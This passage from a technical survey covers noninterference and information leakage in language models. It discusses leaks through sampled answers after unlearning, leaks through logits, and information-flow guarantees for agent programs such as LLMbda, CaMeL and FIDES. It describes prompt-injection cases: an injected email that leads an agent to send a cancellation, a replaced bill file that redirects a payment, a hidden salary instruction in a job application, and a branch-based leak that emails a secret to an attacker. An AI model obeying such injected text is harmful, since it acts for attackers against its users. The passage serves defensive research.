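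The theorem also sets no minimum difference between the probabilities. If a token has probability 0.5 under s and 0.500001 under s′, an observer who only counts tokens needs about 9 trillion samples to tell the secrets apart with an error of at most 1%, by the bound used earlier.

The theorem also doesn't make it possible to recover a prompt from an answer. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers prompts exactly, and it recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts they tried on the small model GPT-2. But it uses the internal state at every position of the prompt, which a customer never sees. Although each prompt leads to a different internal state, under plain sampling every text can follow every prompt, so an answer is only evidence about which prompt produced it.

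Exact equality is still possible in a few special cases. If the secret never enters the prompt, the probabilities cannot depend on it. Greedy decoding can also produce the same text under both secrets even when the probabilities differ, as shown earlier.

### How small differences add up over a text

If exact equality is out of reach, the natural question is how large a difference per token is acceptable. The measure that adds up most simply over a text is relative entropy. For next-token distributions P under s and Q under s′, it is

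D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w)),

where the sum runs over all tokens w. It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when s is the true secret, and its unit is the nat. Plain sampling keeps it finite because no Q(w) is zero. Truncated sampling can make it infinite, since s may allow a token that s′ excludes.

The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the text is a sum over its tokens. Taking averages gives the chain rule:

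D(whole text) = the sum, over all positions, of the average D at that position,

where the average runs over the earlier tokens as the model draws them under s. If every position contributes 0.01 nats, a text of 500 tokens contributes 5 nats. The average log-likelihood ratio is then 5, which corresponds to a factor of e⁵, or about 148, in favour of the true secret. This is a geometric mean, and the factor for a particular text may be much larger or smaller.

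Small differences in token probabilities can add up to reveal a secret. A choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.57 and 0.43 under s, and 0.5 each under s′, adds about 0.01 nats to the expected log-likelihood ratio under s. One such token lets an observer guess the secret with probability 0.535 if both secrets are equally likely beforehand. For 500 independent choices of this kind, the log-likelihood ratio is roughly normally distributed, with mean 5 and variance 10 under s. It falls below zero about 6% of the time, so the observer guesses correctly from a single text about 94% of the time.

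By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy. The distance for a 500-token answer therefore stays below 0.01 if the answer's relative entropy is below 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002 nats, or 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token. For a choice between two tokens, that allows a probability to shift from 0.5 to about 0.50045.

The two tolerances defined earlier can be misleading when one states them per token. Suppose the total variation distance is at most 0.001 at every token. Over 500 tokens the distance is at most 500 × 0.001 = 0.5, and the real figure depends on the form of the leak:

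| Leak at each token | Distance per token | Distance over 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| the model prints its secret with probability 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.39 |
| an even choice shifts from 0.5 to 0.501 | 0.001 | at most 0.022 |

A ratio bound on each token gives a valid bound for a whole text, but it can be very pessimistic. If no token's probability changes by more than a factor of 1.01, the probability of a 500-token text changes by at most 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. The same bound also limits the relative entropy to about 0.00005 nats per token and 0.025 nats in total, so the average factor is at most about 1.025. The change reaches 145 only if every token's probability changes by the full factor of 1.01 in the same direction.

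Real secrets do not contribute the same amount of relative entropy at every position. If a secret affects only the answer to one factual question, most of the relative entropy may come from a single word, and the following words may depend only on the text already written. A secret that influences tone or choice of subject may contribute a little at many positions. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), the system prompt gives a model a secret word, and the model then writes a text of varying length: a short joke, a long joke, an essay or a story of five to eight paragraphs. In some conditions the prompt tells the model not to mention or hint at the word, and in a stricter one it tells the model to avoid any themes, imagery or word choices associated with it.

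The chain rule shows why even perfect obedience to the stricter instruction might not satisfy noninterference. If the secret word is "ocean" and the model never writes about ships, beaches or fish, the distribution of its stories differs from what it would be if the secret word were "violin". An observer who reads enough stories can notice which subjects are missing. Probabilistic noninterference requires the model to mention the sea as often as it would under any other secret word.

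### One answer or many

The allowance above assumes the observer sees one answer. If the observer can ask the same question n times and get independent answers, the relative entropy is n times as large, so an approximate guarantee must include the number of answers it covers. Keeping the distance below 0.01 for 1000 answers of 500 tokens each lowers the allowance from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token.

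Research on unlearning shows how much repeated answers matter in practice. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. Here the secret is in the model's parameters instead of its prompt. Evaluators mostly used greedy decoding, which gives one answer per question. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2025) compared this with sampling.

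One test used a version of the Llama 2 model from which other researchers had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the keyword the question asked for. Greedy decoding revealed no remaining knowledge, but sampling produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the probability of a leak exceeded 10%.

This figure is the share of questions with a high upper bound on the leak rate, so the actual rates may be lower. The bound also depends on the number of samples. By the 3/n rule given earlier, it is about 0.3% after 1024 answers without a leak and about 10% after 28.

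Their other unlearning test used TOFU, a set of 200 profiles of invented authors, and the small model Phi-1.5. They scored answers by ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording with the correct answer from 0 to 1. The methods in the table are five ways to make the model forget some of the profiles:

| Method | Greedy answer | Average of sampled answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
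| RMU | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Gradient difference | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| NPO with their additions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

On average, sampled answers revealed no more than the greedy answer, and for RMU they revealed less. But greedy decoding did not show how much the sampled answers varied. For one question, Scholten and colleagues drew 1024 answers from models whose greedy answers had the same score, and found clearly different distributions. Their additions to NPO penalise entropy, a measure of how spread out the token probabilities are, on questions about the forgotten material, and set the temperature to zero when the model is confident. This removes the variation, but the model is still unsafe if the one answer it always gives is harmful.

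In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) later measured how the leak grows with the number of answers. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers. If a leak scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, this is the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks. A question with a 2% leak probability per answer has a leak@128 of 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 0.92.

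On TOFU they used a Llama model with about one billion parameters and plain sampling at temperature 1. A separate language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. These are averages over the questions about the forgotten profiles:

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
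| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| NPO with the entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE, their own method | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The model with the entropy penalty leaked more than plain NPO for every number of answers tested. RULE instead repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and adds those that leak to the material the model must forget.

The retrained model's row is the most informative because it shows that a correct answer doesn't prove that a model remembers anything. That model never saw the forgotten profiles, yet with 128 answers per question it gave at least one correct answer to well over half of the questions, presumably by guessing. In another of their tests, the question was which number replaced a Polish bus route, and a model trained without the article still produced the right number in at least one of 64 answers.

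If the secret is what the forgotten profiles contained, noninterference instead implies that an unlearned model should have the same output distribution as a model that never saw them. NPO gives correct answers too often to meet this standard, and RULE gives them too rarely. The average total variation distance between RULE's single answers and the retrained model's is at least 0.169 − 0.001 = 0.168, because the distance cannot be smaller than the difference in how often a leak occurs. For NPO, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.037. A model that avoids the right answer more often than chance would allow also reveals that somebody made it avoid that answer. RULE is still the better choice for a developer who only wants to keep the text of the profiles from appearing.

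Reisizadeh and colleagues also varied the decoding rule. With a top-p limit of 0.2, sampling more answers hardly increased the leak on TOFU, even at temperature 1. Without truncation, the leak grew with the number of answers even at temperature 0.2. A low top-p limit often leaves only the most likely token, so further answers add little. Truncation protected these models only because their most likely tokens were mostly harmless, and in the yes/no example the same limit makes the leak certain.

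This also explains a disagreement about which test is harder to pass. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes greedy decoding as "stricter than sampling" and uses it to find failures. If the forgotten answer is still the most likely one, with probability 0.6 for example, greedy decoding produces it every time, while a single sample misses it 40% of the time. If the forgotten answer has probability 0.1 and another answer is more likely, greedy decoding never produces it, but at least one of 50 samples contains it with probability 0.995.

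### Seeing the probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens with the text. In exact arithmetic, these probabilities are a fixed function of the prompt, so the system is deterministic to an observer who sees all of them, and the possibilistic and probabilistic definitions coincide. If a token has probability 0.501 under secret s and 0.499 under s′, an observer needs about a million samples to tell the secrets apart by counting, but only one query if the service returns the token's probability and the observer knows which value belongs to which secret.

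An observer who sees more therefore needs fewer queries. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives the minimum number as log(1/error) divided by the bits leaked per query, and reports that showing a model's scores or its reasoning leaks about 0.5 more bits per query. At an error rate of 1%, raising the leak from 0.1 to 0.6 bits per query lowers the minimum from about 66 queries to about 11.

Rounding the published probabilities only partly helps. At two decimal places, 0.501 and 0.499 both become 0.50, but 0.5051 and 0.5049 become 0.51 and 0.50.

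Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much irrelevant input survives in the scores, or logits. They showed models that accept both images and text an image and asked whether it contained a particular object, to be answered in one word. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict other facts about the image from the scores for the first token of the answer. They used 2400 computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects, with several kinds of added noise, and a collection of ordinary photographs.

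One of the facts in the photographs was whether a person appeared in them, when the question was about something else. The table gives the probes' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on photographs with and without a person, so 0.5 is chance:

| What the probe receives | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best internal state | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| The scores for "yes" and "no" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
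| About 70 to 80 scores | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Several hundred scores | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| The same, with only the top 20 per answer visible | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

These probes recover nothing about the person from the two scores that matter for the answer, but they recover almost as much from several hundred scores as from the internal states. So most of this information is in the scores of tokens that the model would almost never choose. An observer who sees only "yes" or "no" gets very little of it.

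The experiment does not test noninterference directly. A photograph of a tie is likely to show a person too, so a probe could predict the person from the object named in the question, without any information from the image. This is less of a concern for the computer-generated scenes, where a question about a blue cylinder does not give its size. The probes still predicted colour, material and size well above chance, even when the question had not mentioned them. The results cover only the first token of an answer, and a stronger classifier might extract more information.

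Hiding all but the top 20 scores made the probes less accurate but did not remove the leak. According to Fedzechkina and colleagues, many commercial services show 20 scores. On the computer-generated scenes, their probes needed about 5000 queries to approach their best performance, but they did better than chance with 100 queries, even when given only the top 20 scores.

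## Guarantees for programs that call a language model

A model that receives a secret in its prompt will almost never satisfy exact noninterference, but the program that calls the model can. The program decides what goes into each prompt and what happens to each answer. Suppose a company's program contains these lines:

```
a := the model's answer to the customer's question
b := the model's answer to the question and a secret file
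print a
add b to the secret file
```

If the secret file changes, the prompt for a stays the same, so a keeps its distribution. The distribution of b may change, but b never reaches a public output. The program therefore satisfies probabilistic noninterference for any model in which the distribution of each answer depends only on its own prompt. This kind of proof treats the model as an arbitrary sampler that takes a text and returns a random text with unknown probabilities.

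*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves such a guarantee for every program in LLMbda, a small language designed for agents. Agents are programs in which a model chooses actions, such as sending an email, or writes code that the program runs. They are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent only needs to read, and the model obeys them. LLMbda therefore tracks whether data are trusted as well as whether they are secret.

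### Labels on values and conversations

Every value in LLMbda carries a label. In the simplest version, the label is a set that may contain the marks S (secret) and U (untrusted). A value computed from several others carries all their marks. A public observer sees only values not marked S. To study prompt injection, one instead considers an observer who sees only values not marked U, and checks whether untrusted inputs can affect what this observer sees.

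A conversation is the list of prompts and responses so far, and it has a single label. Programs change it with four operations:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| send | adds a prompt to the conversation, which takes on the prompt's marks |
| recv | draws a response from the model, adds it to the conversation and evaluates it as code, whose result carries the conversation's marks |
| fork | evaluates an expression that may use the conversation, then restores the conversation as it was |
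| clear | empties the conversation and drops the marks that came from its messages |

The interpreter also keeps a label for the code it is currently running. Inside a branch on a secret, this label contains S, and so does the label of everything the branch computes. That alone does not stop implicit flows, as this program shows:

```
send "Remember this: x is false"
if secret then send "Set x to true"
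ask the model for x
```

If the secret is true, the conversation gains a message marked S. If it is false, the program skips the second send, so the conversation and the model's answer stay public. That answer is probably "false", and a public observer who sees it can infer the secret. The interpreter therefore stops any program that tries to send to a public conversation from inside a secret branch. Austin and Flanagan introduced this rule for ordinary variables.

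Programs can also check labels. An assertion stops the program if a value carries a forbidden mark, so the author of an email tool can require that the subject and body be trusted. Garby and colleagues give an example in which a user wants to remind Bob of a meeting, but Bob's last email contains injected text asking for a cancellation note. An agent that kept everything in one conversation sent the cancellation, and the message carried the mark U.

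In the safer version, the model writes a plan as code before the program reads the email. The plan has a model in a forked and cleared conversation extract Bob's address. The address carries the label U, but the subject and body do not because they come from the plan, so the message passes the check. The guarantee implies that no change to Bob's email can alter the subject or body of a message that passes, though a change could still alter the address.

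### The distribution over final states

A program's denotation, or meaning, assigns a probability to each final state, which consists of a conversation and a value. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the responses it drew from the model. The probability of a final state is the sum of the probabilities of the runs that end in it.

Suppose a program asks the model twice to toss a biased coin and adds the results. Each time, the model returns 1 for heads with probability 0.3 and 0 for tails with probability 0.7. If the program keeps the conversation, there are four final states, with probabilities 0.09, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.49, because the conversation records the order of the answers. If it makes each request inside a fork, the conversation ends empty and only the sum remains. The sum is 0 with probability 0.49, 1 with probability 0.42 and 2 with probability 0.09.

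The denotation is a subdistribution, and the missing probability is the probability that a run stops with an error, such as a failed label check, or never finishes.

Garby and colleagues define what an observer sees by grouping the final states that look the same to that observer and adding their probabilities. Ideal probabilistic noninterference requires that any two starting states that look the same to the observer give the same grouped subdistribution. LLMbda cannot meet this requirement because the interpreter stops the program above if the secret is true and lets it finish if false, so the probability of finishing depends on the secret.

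### Ignoring whether the program finishes

Garby and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement to one they call termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. The two subdistributions no longer have to be equal, but they must be compatible. Subdistributions μ and ν are compatible if there is a third subdistribution ω, with total probability at most 1, such that

μ(o) ≤ ω(o) and ν(o) ≤ ω(o) for every output o.

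In other words, one could make the two programs behave identically just by letting them finish more often. Here is an example:

```
l := 0 with probability 0.6, or 1 with probability 0.4
if the secret is s and l = 1, loop forever with probability 1/2
if the secret is s′ and l = 0, loop forever with probability 1/6
print l
```

| Secret | Prints 0 | Prints 1 | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
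| s′ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| larger of the two | 0.6 | 0.4 | |

Any common upper bound must assign each output at least the larger of its two probabilities. These maxima are 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1, so the two subdistributions are compatible.

Garby and colleagues tried and rejected a definition that compares probabilities only among the runs that finish. In the example, a run that finishes prints 0 with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 under s and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 under s′. That definition would therefore reject the program, although the secret never affects the value of l and only determines which runs finish, which the termination-insensitive definition for deterministic programs allows.

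Compatibility still limits how much the outputs may differ. For two numbers, the larger is half their sum plus half their absolute difference. Adding this up over all outputs gives

sum of the maxima = 1 − (average probability of not finishing) + (distance between μ and ν),

where the distance is the total variation distance, taken over the printed outputs only. The two subdistributions are therefore compatible exactly when the distance is no larger than the average probability of not finishing. Garby and colleagues prove the half of this statement that bounds the leak. In the example, the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15 and the average probability of not finishing is also 0.15, so the program leaks as much as the definition permits. An observer who could also tell that a run will never finish would face a distance of 0.2.

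If both programs always finish, the permitted distance is 0 and the definition reduces to exact probabilistic noninterference. If the model is deterministic, the definition reduces to the usual one that compares only runs that finish.

Garby and colleagues derived compatibility from a general method by Hunt, Sands and Stucki for making a security definition ignore termination. They then found that Smith and Alpízar had proposed essentially the same property in 2011 for programs that toss coins and pass a type check. Smith and Alpízar had also proved the bound and both special cases. Unruh had used an equivalent condition in cryptography.

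The definition also accepts programs that reveal a secret outright, as long as they rarely finish:

```
g := a random number from 0 to 9999
if g is not the PIN, loop forever
print g
```

This program prints the right PIN or nothing. For any two PINs, the maxima are 0.0001 each, so the subdistributions are compatible. On average, only one run in 10,000 finishes, but someone who can restart the program until it prints something will eventually learn the PIN.

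### Proof by skipping secret computation

To prove that every LLMbda program satisfies the definition, Garby and colleagues construct the upper bound ω directly. They define a second way of running programs, which skips secret computations as it reaches them. Smith and Alpízar built their bound by deleting the secret parts of a program's text, which does not work for agents because the model writes some of the code while the program runs.

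For a given observer, the skipping version runs like the normal one except at steps that depend on a label the observer cannot see. Instead of applying a function with such a label, it returns an empty record with the same label and continues. It treats branches on secrets and secret conversations the same way.

The proof then needs three facts:

1. Every result the observer can see is at least as likely in the skipping version as in the normal one. Skipping can remove an infinite loop or an error, but it never changes a visible value.
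2. The skipping version gives the same subdistribution for any two starting states that look alike to the observer. It never computes with the hidden data, and the visible conversations are identical in both cases, so the model draws its responses from the same distribution.
3. The probabilities in the skipping version sum to at most 1.

The skipping version's subdistribution is therefore an upper bound for both secrets. In the example with l, the skipping version omits both lines that loop, so it prints 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. These probabilities match the row of maxima in the table.

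The proof assumes nothing about how good the model is or how the program turns its responses into code. Even if an attacker fully controls the model and can make it write any code, that code runs with the label of the conversation it came from. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean and proved that its results follow the denotation, so the theorem applies to the program that calls the model.

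### What the theorem assumes

The model of LLMbda assumes that the server draws each response independently, with probabilities that depend only on the conversation. A server that processes requests in shared batches may violate this assumption, because the secret prompt for b in the opening example could affect the text of a. The denotation also does not model time, so the theorem does not cover what an observer can learn from how long an answer takes.

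Garby and colleagues also assume that all data sources and tools are part of the program. They acknowledge this limitation, since real agents use outside services that change on their own. The developer must label the sources correctly and put a check before every sensitive action.

The theorem does not rule out a leak through termination, which is small for a single run but grows with repetition. Suppose a program stops with an error if the first bit of a key is 1 and otherwise finishes. Someone who sees whether it finished learns that bit. If they can repeat this for each of the other bits, they learn a 128-bit key in 128 runs.

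Agents are likely to cause this repetition because they often retry after an error. LLMbda limits the problem by putting retry loops inside the language, where a failed label check ends the whole run before the loop can react. But a script that restarts the interpreter from outside would reopen the leak.

Finally, the theorem does not cover the contents of a value already marked S. If a model summarises a secret file, the summary is also secret, but the theorem does not limit how much of the file it reveals. To find that out before publishing the summary, a company would still have to measure the model's output distribution.

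### Treating untrusted data as trusted

Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the amount comes from the file, but the payment tool accepts only trusted amounts. LLMbda's endorse operation removes the mark U from a value and keeps the mark S. Garby and colleagues prove that the guarantee for secrets still holds in programs that use endorse, whatever the attacker puts in the untrusted data.

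Endorsement weakens the guarantee against injection, but a program can limit how much. If it endorses only values from a fixed list of four categories, each endorsement gives the attacker at most two bits of influence. An endorsement inside code that came from untrusted data has no effect, because the result takes on that code's marks.

Garby and colleagues tested an agent called Randori, written in LLMbda, on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The suite has 16 user tasks and nine attacks on each. They ran every combination three times with each of three models, and the attack succeeded in two of the 1296 runs. Both runs used the same attack on the same task, in which the user asked the agent to pay as instructed in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent's plan endorsed them.

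In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan written before the agent reads the attacker's text. The plan's structure alone is generally enough to stop these attacks, so not all of the other cases can be attributed to the labels.

Without attacks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2. CaMeL, an earlier system with a similar design, completed 32 with its security checks off and 18 with them on. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves, and Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies. The confidence intervals also extend about 20 percentage points on each side, so there could still be a moderate difference between Randori and CaMeL without checks. Removing endorsement reduced Randori's completed runs from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

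### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL and FIDES, another system that tracks labels, both build on the dual-LLM pattern. In this pattern, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads untrusted data but can only return values. Garby and colleagues compare both systems with their own, and the account here of the weaknesses of CaMeL and FIDES comes from them.

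In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs. CaMeL has no theorem comparable to LLMbda's, and its designers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues found a leak of a kind that Fenton described in 1974. In outline, the program is:

```
rich := true;  tmp := true
if balance > threshold then tmp := false
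if tmp then rich := false
if rich then send an email to the attacker
```

If the balance is above the threshold, tmp becomes false and is marked S. The program skips the third line, so rich keeps its public label and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, the program skips the assignment in the second line, so tmp keeps its public label. The third line then sets rich to false, and no email goes out. In both cases rich is public but equals the secret, because CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. LLMbda avoids this with the rule that stops a secret branch from changing public state.

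CaMeL also runs its retry loop in ordinary Python, outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Whether a security check blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop can retry without limit, so the whole secret can leak one bit at a time. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the leak, but gives no formal guarantee. Randori instead lets the model practise on invented data, where mistakes reveal nothing, before it writes the final plan.

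*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, with a noninterference theorem for one particular agent loop, in which the developer can choose the tools but not the structure. Its guarantee for secrets covers explicit flows but not implicit ones. Its theorem also treats the model as a deterministic function, while LLMbda's covers a model that samples. FIDES can optionally exempt values from a small set, such as yes or no, on the ground that they can carry little influence. Garby and colleagues object that an auditor cannot tell from a run whether such a value was harmless or a real leak.

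| System | Programs the theorem covers | Flows of secrets through branches | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | no theorem | tracked, with gaps | no theorem |
| FIDES | one agent loop, any tools | ignored | deterministic |
| LLMbda | every program in the language, including generated code | covered, except through termination | random |

### When everything ends up secret

All these guarantees treat a model's response as if it depended on everything in its prompt. If an assistant reads 50 documents and one is secret, its whole answer is treated as secret, even if it used only the other 49. The FIDES paper describes this rule as sound but possibly too conservative. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem and notes that, for now, one can only assume the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

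A program can reduce the problem by putting sensitive documents in separate conversations, but this does not help if the model must see all the documents together to find the relevant ones.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, instead drop the labels of documents that made little difference. Their method first runs the model on all the documents and gets an answer. It then removes the documents above a candidate label, for example all the secret ones, and measures how well the model would have predicted the same answer without them. The measure is perplexity, which for an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

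(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token. The candidate label is acceptable if perplexity rises by no more than a chosen tolerance λ. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 given all the documents, so its perplexity is 1.58. If the probabilities without the secret documents are 0.75 and 0.5, perplexity is 1.63, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the answer can be labeled public. If removing the secret documents instead lowers the first probability to 0.1, perplexity rises to 4.47 and the answer stays secret.

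Once it has chosen a label, the method runs the model again on the reduced set of documents and returns the new answer, because the original answer may contain information from the secret documents. The method also saves work by comparing labels instead of sets of documents. Twenty documents have about a million subsets, but if the only labels are "secret" and "public", there is just one reduced set to try.

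Siddiqui and colleagues prove that the search finds all the most permissive acceptable labels if adding a document never makes the model's prediction worse, but they note that this condition can fail in practice. Across three datasets, the method found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases and improved on the cautious label in at least 50%.

This procedure does not satisfy noninterference, because the choice of label depends on the secret. Suppose the public documents suggest that the answer is "yes". If a secret document confirms this, the public documents predict the answer well, so the user usually receives a public answer. If the secret document contradicts it, the answer usually stays secret. Let the probability of a public answer be 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

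If the program stops whenever the answer is secret, the two subdistributions are compatible, since the public answers come from the same distribution in both cases. The user can still learn something by noticing that no answer came. If the program prints a refusal, the probabilities of an answer and a refusal are 0.9 and 0.1 in one case, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other. The maxima, 0.9 and 0.8, sum to 1.7, which is more than 1, so the program fails even the termination-insensitive definition.

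### Measuring how much flows through the model

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, argue that noninterference is too strong a target for agents, because any token in a prompt may slightly affect any later token. Instead of a yes or no, their method, Geometric Information Flow, gives the number of bits that flow from each part of a prompt into the output. In one of their examples, a job application contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The method attributes 82 bits of flow into the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's real criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

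A model represents each token of its prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method asks what would happen if one added a little random noise, with variance τ, to the embeddings of one part of the prompt. The flow is the mutual information between the noise and the next token, meaning how much the token reveals about the noise on average. Computing this exactly is impractical, so Štorek and colleagues replace the model with a simpler channel that responds to small changes in the same way. The flow through that channel is

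½ × [ln(1 + τm₁) + ln(1 + τm₂) + …],

where m₁, m₂ and so on measure how strongly the next-token distribution responds to changes in independent directions of the embedding.

They prove, and check in Lean, that the true flow exceeds this figure by at most an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches 0. They call this local soundness. It requires the model to behave almost linearly near the prompt, and it gives no bound on the error at any fixed τ. In practice the method estimates the sum m₁ + m₂ + … from random probes, so the guarantee is also probabilistic. With 38 probes, the estimate is within 50% of the true sum with probability at least 95%.

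Local soundness concerns small changes to one prompt, while noninterference compares any two secrets, which can lead to very different output probabilities. Suppose a model has two output tokens, A and B, and a number e represents the secret. A's score exceeds B's by 2e, where e is 4.605 if the secret is "yes" and −4.605 if it is "no". The softmax then gives A a probability of 0.9999 for "yes" and 0.0001 for "no", so one token reveals the secret almost perfectly.

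With a single direction, m is the square of the rate at which the score gap changes, multiplied by the probabilities of A and B. Here it is 4 × 0.9999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0004, under either secret. With τ = 0.01, the measured flow is about 0.000002 nats. But if the two secrets are equally likely, the token carries about 0.69 nats of information about which one is present, close to the maximum of ln 2. The measured flow is small because the model is confident, so a little noise in the embedding hardly changes its answer, even though swapping the secrets reverses that answer.

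A low score is therefore evidence that the output is insensitive to small changes, and a program that removes labels because of a low score loses the guarantee that the label rules provide. Štorek and colleagues use the scores to select suspicious parts of a prompt for another language model, which makes the final decision. In tests with six open-weight models on three benchmarks, they report that the scores alone flagged almost all the real violations (near-perfect recall). Scores from small models also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, so the method may work on services whose internal states are hidden.
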